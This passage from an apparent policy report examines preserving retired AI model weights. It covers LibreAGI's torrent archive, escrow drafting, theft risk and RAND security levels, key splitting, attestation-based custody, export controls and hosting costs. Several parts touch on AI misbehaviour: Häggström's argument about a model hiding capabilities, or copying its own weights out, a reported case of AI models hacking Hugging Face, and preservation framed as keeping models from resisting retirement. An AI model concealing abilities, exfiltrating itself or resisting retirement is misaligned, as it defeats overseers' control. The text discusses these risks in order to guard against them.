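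According to 量子位, OpenAI had not replied to the requests for the weights by mid-October. The campaigner BlueBeba complains that the company considers GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold permanently. Both could be true if the old weights reveal methods that OpenAI still uses. OpenAI may also worry about publishing a model that a Munich court has found to contain song lyrics, though it hasn't given this as a reason.

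The coalition's fallback request deserves more attention than it has received. OpenAI could promise to store the weights without revealing any secrets, and could set a date to reconsider publishing them. Lify's request on the developer forum is similarly limited: "I am not asking for access. I am asking for disclosure."

### LibreAGI and the survival of published models

Published weights can disappear too. Most people download them from Hugging Face, and if the uploader deletes the page, the model survives only on the disks of people who already have it. LibreAGI is a members' archive meant to prevent this. Alvy reported on it in November in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which also lists two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin.

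LibreAGI uses BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central store. A server called a tracker connects the people who have pieces. Someone who keeps uploading after finishing a download is "seeding", and a file remains available only while somebody seeds a complete set of pieces. llama.garden, a separate site that lists models, has a form for reporting torrents that nobody can download because they have no seeders left.

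People can join LibreAGI by invitation or by an application that staff review. Applicants give a name to go by, their reason for joining and the models they intend to seed, and may add a link to their work. The site doesn't ask for an email address. Park (2026) explains in *LibreAGI* that members earn credit based on a model's size and how long they seed it. The rate is four times the base rate when only one copy is left. Each member counts as one copy however many machines they use, so running a rare model on several computers doesn't make it look safer.

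The extra credit goes where it helps most. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of dropping out in a given year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them. The chance of losing a model that year is then 30% with one copy, 9% with two, and about 0.2% with five. Real members are less independent, since many might leave together if the site became unpopular or went offline.

The archive has some protection against closure. Anyone can download its signed catalog, which contains the information needed to recreate each torrent, so another group could start a new tracker and reconnect the people who still have the files. This works only if somebody has saved the catalog in advance and the members have kept their copies. Until a new tracker appears, the torrents' privacy setting stops members' software from finding other members by other means.

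Park's inspection of the catalog on November 30, 2026 suggests a much smaller project than the Noah's ark of Alvy's title. The catalog listed 33 items totaling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on a single one-terabyte drive. Thirty belonged to the Qwen family of Chinese models, and 23 were versions altered to stop them refusing requests. Every item matched its source on Hugging Face, and all the source pages were still online, so LibreAGI had not yet rescued anything in its public catalog from deletion. Park could not see how many copies members were seeding. The site doesn't name its operator, so outsiders have nobody to hold responsible.

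Its rules also exclude most of the models discussed here. Uploads must match a public Hugging Face page and carry an Apache 2.0, MIT or Qwen license. GPT-4o would qualify if OpenAI published it there on the terms opensource4o wants, but not under the noncommercial license in *Save GPT-4o*. Grok 2 doesn't qualify because its license isn't one of the three accepted.

### Drafting release conditions for an insolvent developer

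For a closed model, an archive can be the beneficiary of an escrow agreement, so that it receives the weights if the developer fails. For example, a developer called Larch might sign this clause: "The agent shall release the model if Larch becomes insolvent or ceases to support it."

Two years later Larch owes $900 million. It has $700 million in cash and equipment, plus the weights of all its models. Its managers value those weights at $300 million, which makes the company solvent, while the archive's accountant values them at $50 million, which makes it insolvent. Larch is still paying its bills because an investor lends it money every month. American law uses "insolvent" both for a company whose debts exceed its assets and for one that can't pay its debts as they fall due, and the contract doesn't specify which definition applies.

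The archive might argue instead that Larch stopped supporting the model when it retired it. Larch would reply that nobody signs an escrow agreement intending to give the weights away immediately. Even if the archive won, "the model" could mean the weight files without the tokenizer or serving code, and the clause doesn't identify who receives them. A cautious escrow agent would release nothing until a court decided. If Larch filed for bankruptcy in the meantime, its creditors could argue that the clause was void because insolvency triggered it.

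A better draft relies on events that the agent can check without valuing the company:

1. Larch grants the archive a license to store the complete handover package and let approved researchers use it. The license takes effect on signing, and the escrow agreement supplements it. The archive may not publish the weights before an agreed date.
2. The archive may request release if Larch fails to pay the escrow fee within 30 days of a written reminder. It may also do so if Larch misses two consecutive quarterly statements, signed by an officer, that it still holds two copies matching the deposited hashes, or if Larch closes and no successor accepts its duties in writing.
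3. Retirement of the model is not by itself a reason for release.
4. Larch has 14 days to object, and only on the ground that the event did not happen. An arbitrator named in the contract then decides within 30 days.
5. If Larch does not object, or loses, the agent delivers the whole package to the archive and to nobody else.
6. Larch prepays three years of fees into a separate account, which the agent may use only to maintain the deposit if Larch stops paying.

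If a fee goes unpaid, this process takes at most 74 days from the reminder to the arbitrator's decision, provided the archive acts at once. The prepaid account keeps the deposit safe during that time and during a longer court case.

The license begins on signing because Larch could still file for bankruptcy on day 40. Section 365(n), which protects license holders in a bankruptcy, also covers agreements supplementary to the license. If the archive chooses to keep its rights and asks in writing, the bankruptcy trustee may not interfere with a contractual right to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a template for New York, has separate parts for these protections, verification, disputes and the license after release. It also covers lenders' claims on the deposited material, which Larch's draft does not yet address. Larch would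 need its lenders to agree in writing that their claims don't override the archive's license.

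## Preventing theft and misuse of transferred weights

A custodian that honors its contract in full can still have the weights stolen. Transferring a patient to another hospital carries no equivalent risk, because a patient cannot be copied. The protection a model needs depends mainly on what a thief could do with it.

### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

While a developer is serving a model, it can ban a user, add a safety filter or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this with a copy that someone else holds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can get around a model's safeguards by training it further or finding prompts that defeat them. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer may not know about the theft if the thief keeps quiet.

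According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimates that the computing cost of running a stolen model is less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

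By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked beyond recovery. It cites the leak of Meta's first Llama model.

### How a second copy changes the odds

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights. One is to look for "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", and a poorly protected archive would hold such copies. Companies that specialize in hosting models are vulnerable too. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026.

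But a second copy also protects against fire, failed drives and unpaid storage bills. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose each site has a 1% chance of theft every year and, separately, a 1% chance of accidentally losing its copy, and that events at one site don't affect the others.

If a site has a 1% chance of theft each year, its chance of at least one theft over 20 years is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With two sites, the chance of theft from at least one rises to about 33%. A second site reduces the risk of accidental loss, however, because the model disappears only if both sites lose it. If each site also has an 18% chance of losing the model, the chance that both do is about 3%.

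| Independent sites | Theft from at least one in 20 years | Loss of every copy in 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 33% | 3% |
| Three | 45% | 0.6% |

The second site raises the risk of theft by 15 percentage points and lowers the risk of loss by the same amount. These changes are always equal if the two rates are equal, so in this example a second copy is worth having only if losing the model would be worse than having it stolen. That is probably true of an old chatbot that many published experiments relied on, but not of a model that could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. A third site is rarely worth adding, because it raises the risk of theft by another 12 points and lowers the risk of loss by less than three.

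If the custodians check their copies every year and replace a lost one from the other site, they lose everything only if both copies fail in the same year, which lowers the 20-year risk to about 0.2%. They can also make the second site much harder to rob than the first. If it holds the weights on a drive in a vault with no network connection, and the yearly chance of theft there is only 0.1%, adding the second site raises the total theft risk from 18% to about 20%.

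The two custodians' storage sites may not be independent. If both rent storage from the same cloud company, one stolen password could expose both copies, and one billing mistake could delete them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also introduced the scale people now commonly use to discuss weight security. It interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels, each by the attackers a system at that level can probably stop.

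| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with encryption keys in a separate management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
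| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for work with the weights |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as a starting point for security teams, not as a certificate. The experts disagreed more about what states can do than about what amateurs can.

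The limit on outgoing data is simple and effective. If hardware restricts a connection to a million bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes 93 days instead of minutes, but the connection can still carry text replies to researchers.

RAND assumes that a model has to be available online, which makes isolation difficult. An archive that only stores a model can disconnect it completely, so it can easily meet one of the more demanding requirements. Other requirements would be much harder to meet, such as employing security staff around the clock or hiring an elite team to attack its systems. If a developer protects its own copy at SL3 but sends another to a museum at SL1, a thief will target the museum's copy.

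### What companies say about their own security

For Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It said these controls should stop criminal groups, but it didn't claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This falls a little short of SL3, which covers insiders. Google's 2025 safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could greatly help hackers and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level of security Google has achieved.

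Outside evidence is scarce. No developer appears to have published an independent rating of its weight security on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker gives her own estimate of the developers' levels and stresses that nobody states them publicly. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, the scale's designers propose a national "sprint" to reach SL5, so they evidently don't think the industry has reached it. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

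A custodian should ask the developer which protections it uses, since a claim to be "at SL3" may not have been audited. The developer should ask the custodian the same question.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a way to run a model under very strict protection. The design divides the system into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND thinks such a center is feasible now but unsuitable for general use because of its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software is much less of a problem for a retired model, since its developer no longer updates it. The center could still cost far more than an archive can afford.

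### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

The cheapest protection is to encrypt the weight files and store the key separately. A thief who gets only the encrypted files can't run the model. This makes it safer to keep several copies, but whoever holds the key can steal the model, or make it unreadable by losing the key.

Splitting the key deals with both problems. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, each party receives a share, and a chosen number of shares is enough to reconstruct the key. For example, if the key is 7, the developer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each of three parties a point on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point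 can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and a curve instead of a line when more than two parties must agree.

For a retired model, the developer, two archives, a university and a law firm might each hold a share of the encryption key, with any three able to recover it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share over 20 years, independently of the others. The chance that three or more lose theirs, making the key unrecoverable, is about 0.12%. If each share also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves collect three is again about 0.12%. Keeping an extra unencrypted copy of the weights reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft, whereas splitting the key can keep both risks low.

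The arrangement has to work without the developer. If decryption requires the developer's share of the key and the company closes, the archive can't recover the weights. Changing the key after a theft doesn't protect the stolen file, because the thief can keep it until the old key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

### Hardware that has to qualify for the key

An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an administrator of that computer could then copy them. Confidential computing uses special chips to isolate the running program from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it is running, which is called attestation.

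In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard based on this idea. It is meant to let a developer control where others can decrypt its weights after they leave its servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software allowed to run them. The developer and the custodian both sign it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how a host then gets the key:

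1. The host's software asks a key broker, which the custodian operates, for permission to run the model. The broker replies with a random challenge that works only once.
2. The host's chip signs a statement that includes the challenge, a fingerprint of the software it is running and a temporary encryption key. The manifest can require evidence from the GPU as well.
3. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the evidence is fresh and compares the fingerprint with the approved list.
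4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The host must renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, its software has to stop serving the model and erase the key.

The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the host as one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence in place of a chip's signature. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for an approved fingerprint and withheld it for a changed one. All 91 of the standard's test cases also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and don't check GPU signatures. The results show that the program follows its rules but don't establish whether real hardware would keep the weights secret.

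According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. That is more relevant, though an outside test would be better evidence. Even if the hardware works as intended, an attacker who physically extracts a chip's signing key can forge its attestations, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Siddique adds that approved software can also be unsafe, since attestation won't remove a function that exports the weights.

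The standard is also hard to use for long-term custody. A host in 2040 will need new chips and software, so somebody will have to approve new fingerprints. If the developer has closed by then, nobody may be able to provide its signature. The handover contract should name a successor to sign for the developer, and the archive should keep a separately encrypted copy that doesn't depend on the broker.

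### Comparing a retired model with what anyone can download

These protections cost money and keep researchers out, so a custodian shouldn't apply the strictest ones to every model. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value if anyone can download it. A similar argument applies to a closed model that is no more dangerous than the best open-weight models, since a criminal could use one of those instead.

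The comparison should test specific dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws, helping to make biological weapons or manipulating people, because a model can be worse than others overall and still be unusually good at one of these. The testers should first remove both models' safeguards, as a thief would, and give both the same modern tools. An old model that could do little by itself in 2024 may do more with software that lets it run programs and correct its own mistakes.

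The custodian then needs to repeat the comparison, perhaps every year, because the best downloadable models keep improving. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's open-weight models are closing the country's capability gap with the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

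GPT-4o is near the safe end of the range. OpenAI rated it a low risk for hacking and biological threats in 2024, and newer downloadable models are almost certainly more capable in both areas. Its alleged ability to manipulate users is a stronger reason for caution, and the general progress of open models doesn't show whether they match it there. SL2 would probably be enough for a stored copy, but publishing the weights would first require testing the model for manipulation.

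In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, because of its hacking ability. Even if the company retired the model tomorrow, a stolen copy could give criminals something they can't otherwise get until a downloadable model matches its hacking ability. Anthropic should keep such a model itself, at SL3 or above, and an ordinary museum should decline a copy. The danger should eventually fall as open models catch up and defenders fix the flaws that the model can find.

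One weakness of using this comparison as a safety rule is that if one company publishes a dangerous model, every other company can cite it to argue that its own model adds no risk. Official review may not prevent this. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary federal review of new models exempts American open-weight ones. The argument is still sound for any particular old model, since locking it up won't undo the dangerous model's release.

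Old weights can also be dangerous in ways this comparison misses. They may contain private information from the training data, or help an attacker find prompts that defeat the safeguards of newer models from the same family. A developer should check for both risks before agreeing to publish. Because publication is permanent, a borderline result is a reason to store the model for another year and test again.

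### American export rules

A custodian in another country may need permission from the developer's government. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so export rules also matter to an American museum with foreign staff or visiting researchers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category, 4E091, for model weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that the category covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a license for every destination unless an exception applied. Open-weight models were exempt. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

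In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not rescind the rule, though people often say it did. A year later the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect.

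The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and added controls on chips and on remote access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 is gone, which leaves no standing American export category specifically for model weights. Sanctions and restrictions on military users still apply, and the new chip controls could make it harder to set up a host in Singapore or Brazil unless an American company owns it.

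The government can still restrict a particular model at short notice. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and expose the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone.

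Two weeks later the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organizations, after assessing the danger that the model would reach the wrong people, or "diversion risks", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30.

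The letter's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as controlled technology and its remote use as an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took a narrower view of remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But a museum that received a similar letter would have to stop sharing the model while the legal dispute continued, much as parents in England could not move a child while a court was deciding.

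The most advanced models also face a less formal obstacle. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says the administration has begun choosing which organizations get access to new frontier models, although a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government has not published its framework, and that nobody outside can tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that wants to send a recently restricted model to an archive abroad should first ask the Commerce Department in writing. GPT-4o is much less likely to attract this scrutiny.

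The developer has no control after publication, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so any export review has to come first.

### Are some models too dangerous to keep?

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve all its released models. He accepts much of the case for preservation, including its value to researchers and some precaution about the welfare of AI systems. But he rejects preserving weights as a way to keep models from resisting retirement. He thinks that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should never have deployed that AI.

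Häggström's main objection is that a company may discover a model's dangers only after releasing it. Developers test models before release, but a capable model might hide what it can do, and users have found new abilities in models months after release. He imagines a future Claude model that proves, after release, to be extremely good at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down at once. If it kept the weights, someone could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He thinks keeping them might then be "unacceptably reckless". Since he finds the situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made a promise it might have to break.

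A reader replied that the company could move such a model to an offline, high-security facility, let safety researchers study it there for a limited time and then delete it. Governments do something similar with smallpox, which is officially kept in only two guarded laboratories. Researchers could use the weights to find out why the earlier tests missed the danger and whether new tests would catch it. Logs of the model's behavior would help, but they can't show how it would respond to inputs it never received while it was running.

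The expiry date matters because, with the invented 0.1% yearly chance of theft from a sealed site, the risk is about 0.5% over five years and 2% over twenty. Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on the harm a stolen copy would do. If it would probably lead to an expensive wave of hacking, five years of research could be worth the risk. If it would lead to an epidemic that killed a million people, a 0.5% chance means an average of 5,000 deaths, and it is hard to imagine a study worth that. Häggström seems to me right about the second kind of model but too quick to generalize from it, because a promise can have exceptions.

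Anthropic has since added an exception for extreme cases. This answers much of his complaint about an unconditional promise, but it doesn't specify who decides that a case is extreme. A custodian's contract could improve on this by requiring everyone to stop running the model as soon as the developer or a regulator reports a grave danger, and giving an independent panel 90 days to choose between sealed storage and deletion. The panel would have to delete the weights if it concluded that one theft could cause mass deaths. Any sealed copy would have a deletion date that only the panel could extend.

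Splitting the encryption key makes the weights easier to delete. If any three of five shares can recover the key, destroying three leaves too few to recover it, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable wherever it is, unless somebody has kept a spare key.

The contract should also require sealing the weights immediately and leave deletion for a later decision. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide on the day of the government's letter, and 18 days later the government lifted its restrictions. If the company had destroyed the weights on the first day, it could not have restored the model.

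## What hosting costs and how to search for a host

Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back after 18 days because it had both the weights and the computers to run them. A museum that takes over a retired model may have only the weights. Storing them costs a few hundred dollars a year, while running them around the clock costs hundreds of times as much, so anyone looking for a host should price storing and running the model separately.

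### The price of storage

Nebius, which rents out computers for AI, charges about $0.01 per gigabyte a month to store rarely used files, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. IBM's *Flexible pricing* starts at $10 per terabyte, about the same rate. At that rate, storing three copies of a one-terabyte model would cost about $30 a month, or $360 a year.

Finout (2026), a company that helps businesses manage cloud bills, lists even cheaper archive storage from Amazon and Microsoft at $0.00099 per gigabyte, which would bring the cost of the three copies down to about $36 a year. But according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, customers of Amazon's cheapest tier pay extra to retrieve files and must pay for at least 180 days of storage. A custodian that checks its hashes every year would lose part of the saving because it has to retrieve every file.

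To pay a yearly bill forever, an endowment has to earn enough each year to cover it. At a 3% return after inflation, the endowment must be the annual cost divided by 0.03, which is $12,000 for the $360 plan.

Staff will cost much more than storage under any realistic assumptions about hours and wages. Suppose a technician spends 40 hours a year on checks and contracts at $75 an hour, and each year the custodian rents a large machine for two days, for about $2,000 in total, to confirm that the model still runs. The annual cost rises to $5,360 and the endowment to about $179,000.

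### The price of running a model all year

Renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year, which requires an endowment of $4.7 million. Two dollars is now too low for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that many hosts still use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that its hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. By November 28, 2026, the market price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

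Renting by the hour from an established company costs more. Nebius charges $4.50. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a rate of $5.19 for machines reserved in advance in its main American regions. That rate, which is due for an update in October 2026, is 32% higher than the one in AWS's example from March 2025.

| Price basis for one H100 | Per hour | Eight, all year | Endowment at 3% |
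|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $140,000 | $4.7 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165,000 | $5.5 million |
| Market price, November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $207,000 | $6.9 million |
| List price by the hour (Nebius) | $4.50 | $315,000 | $10.5 million |
| Advance reservation (AWS) | $5.19 | $364,000 | $12.1 million |

A host that can negotiate should pay less than the list price. In mid-October, buyers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while sellers advertised a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also change quickly. They rose 22% in one month, to $3.28 in early September, according to 정's Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

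Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so they can't hold a one-terabyte model unless the host rounds the weights. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and needs at least 16 GPUs at one byte per weight. Sixteen H200s, which have more memory, would cost about $757,000 a year at Nebius' price of $5.40 per GPU per hour.

The host also needs engineers and security, and has to adapt the software when its chips wear out or the cloud company withdraws them. Suppose it pays $100,000 a year for half an engineer's time, $50,000 a year for outside security testing, and $100,000 every five years to move the model to new hardware. That adds $170,000 a year. With eight H100s at $4.50 an hour each, the total is about $485,000 a year, which requires an endowment of about $16.2 million.

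All these endowments assume that costs rise exactly with inflation. If the price of the same computing fell by 10% a year after inflation, the host would divide the annual cost by 0.13 instead of 0.03, and the $10.5 million in the table would shrink to $2.4 million. If the price rose by 1% a year, the host would divide by 0.02 and need $15.8 million. Computing has usually become cheaper over time, but H100s became more expensive in 2026, so a cautious donor shouldn't count on a steep fall.

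Promising ten years of service instead of permanent service would help more reliably. At a constant $315,000 a year, ten years would cost about $2.7 million up front.

### Running it only on request

Researchers rarely need a retired model to be available around the clock, so a host can keep the weights in storage and rent GPUs only when someone needs to run the model. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) explains that paying only for running time suits models with irregular or rare use. The drawback is the "cold start", the wait while a machine loads a model that wasn't already running.

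| Use of eight H100s | Hours a year | Annual cost | Endowment at 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All year, at $4.50 | 8,760 | $315,000 | $10.5 million |
| Ten hours a week, at $4.50 | 520 | $18,700 | $620,000 |
| Two reserved days a month, at $5.19 | 576 | $23,900 | $800,000 |

The cold start costs about $8, because loading a terabyte over a fast connection ties up the eight GPUs for about 13 minutes. A researcher with a batch of 5,000 prompts would hardly notice the delay, but a user who wants to chat every evening would.

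Nebius also rents H100s from $0.79 an hour if it can take them back at short notice, which could suit a batch of prompts that can stop and resume. The greater risk with renting on request is that no machine will be free. SemiAnalysis reports that hourly GPU rentals were sold out in early 2026 and that customers who had GPUs wouldn't give them up. Reserving two days a month in advance is a reasonable compromise.

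Staff costs fall less than computing costs, because somebody still has to maintain the software and approve users. Still, a large university or a single rich donor could fund research access on request, though probably not a permanent public service.

### Why each extra model adds to the bill

Anthropic says serving costs grow roughly in line with the number of models, so keeping twice as many running costs about twice as much, apart from what the company spends on handling more requests.

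The reason is that a GPU can answer a request only if the right weights are in its memory. A machine loaded with Claude Opus 4 can't answer a request for Opus 3, and it can't process requests for the two models together in one batch. Each model therefore needs machines of its own, with some to spare for busy moments. Anthropic retired eight models in 2026. If each needed only one machine with eight H100s, keeping them all would cost about $2.5 million a year at Nebius' price, and keeping another eight next year would double that. (Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the real figure could be much higher.)

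*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how many GPUs rarely used models occupied at Alibaba Cloud, which serves many companies' models. Of 779 models, the least popular 94.1% received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs, or roughly seven GPUs for each of these models.

Sharing machines can keep costs from rising in proportion to the number of models. The simplest way is to load a model when a request arrives and unload it after the reply. Xiang and colleagues show that this saves less than one might expect, because even little-used models can be busy much of the time. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and each takes *T* seconds, a model is busy for a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the time. In their data, a typical little-used model received a request every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer, so it was busy 47% of the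 time. A hundred such models would still need about 47 GPUs.

The Aegaeon system can interrupt one model in the middle of a reply, run another briefly and then return to the first. When Alibaba tried it on several dozen models, the number of GPUs used to run them fell from 1,192 to 213.

A retired model might receive only one request an hour. By the same formula, with the same 17-second replies, it would be busy less than 0.5% of the time. If loading took no time, a hundred such models could nearly always share one machine. The weights in Alibaba's workload averaged 25 gigabytes. If a machine must instead load a terabyte for each request, and this takes 13 minutes, each model occupies a machine for about 20% of the time, and the hundred models need about 20 machines. Faster local disks would reduce that number, as would collecting requests and answering them together once a day.

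Anthropic's statement therefore fairly describes keeping many large models ready for the public at any moment, but is probably too pessimistic for models that researchers open once a week. The company says it is exploring whether it can keep selected models available as it reduces the cost. It also says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". During a shortage, an old model occupies GPUs that a new one could use, even if its users' fees cover the cost of running it.

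### Who might host a model, and why they might refuse

Few developers have offered a retired closed model to anyone, so there is no record of refusals comparable to the one in Tinslee Lewis's case. Organizations' existing work with AI models is documented, but the reasons they would give for refusing a retired one are mostly inference.

Universities have researchers who would use an old model, but many lack the machines to run it. Downes (2026), in *AI for Academic Libraries*, summarizes Kari Weaver's advice that academic librarians use models with about 14 billion weights, which can run on local hardware. A trillion-weight model is about 70 times as large. Some universities do have supercomputers, but they would more likely object that current research projects are already waiting to use them. A university's lawyers might also object to hosting GPT-4o because of the lawsuits alleging that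 it manipulated users.

Archives are showing more interest. heise online's *Humanity's Memory* reports that Internet Archive Switzerland and the University of St. Gallen plan to archive AI models systematically, under the computer scientist Damian Borth. Their archive is the most promising candidate for storage, but it may not want secret weights. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026), which describes a separate project for threatened collections, rejects "dark archives" on the ground that history should not be hidden. It is unknown whether the foundation would apply that principle to a model under a twenty-year confidentiality agreement. Other libraries could also object to secrecy, since Cohen's *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (2026) calls preservation and access the twin responsibilities of research libraries. A fixed opening date would make a sealed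 deposit easier for them to accept.

Cloud companies have the machines, and some already run closed models under contract, as Amazon does with Claude. They would probably refuse because of cost. Alibaba's figures show how much capacity unpopular models waste. The closest case to an actual refusal is Grok 2, which has no listed host despite 92 requests, but nobody knows whether any company considered hosting it and declined.

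A rival developer could run almost any model, but it would have little reason to keep a competitor's product running and might inherit complaints about it. The original developer might not offer the model to a rival, for fear of revealing its methods. All of this is inference.

User groups have the strongest motive. Volunteer networks such as LibreAGI store published models but don't run a service, and no developer is likely to trust anonymous volunteers with secret weights. But users could pay someone else to be the host. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large a machine GPT-4o needs, but if one with eight H100s were enough, about 2,000 people paying $20 a month would cover the $485,000 a year estimated above. That is less than a tenth of the signatures on the largest petition for GPT-4o, though people who signed for free might not pay.

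Most of these organizations would also have to refuse a model as hazardous as Claude Mythos Preview, because they could not meet the security requirements.

### A search procedure

A search for a host for a retired model could avoid many of the flaws that White and Pope see in hospital transfers if developers agreed on the rules in advance. Someone other than the developer, perhaps a library association, should run the search, because a developer that wants to get rid of a model may stop looking after a few quick refusals.

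1. Keep a standing list of hosts. Texas's hospital registry had three providers on it in 2016, so a list that anyone may join isn't enough. The organizer should recruit members and ask them every year what they could store or run, at what level of security and in which country. It should list custodians and hosts separately, since an archive that can't run a model may still be glad to store it.

2. Send everyone the same description of the model. It should give the facts a host needs to decide, without the developer's opinion of whether the model is worth keeping. For the imaginary developer Larch, it might look like this:

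| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Storage for 20 years, with research access two days a month and no public service |
| Files | 1 terabyte: 500 billion weights at two bytes each |
| Machine | Eight H200 GPUs, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total |
| Security | Encrypted storage, and no internet connection during research sessions |
| Rights | Confidential license signed; publication allowed after 20 years |
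| Known risks | Less capable at hacking than current open-weight models; one lawsuit pending |
| Funding | $760,000 in a separate account |

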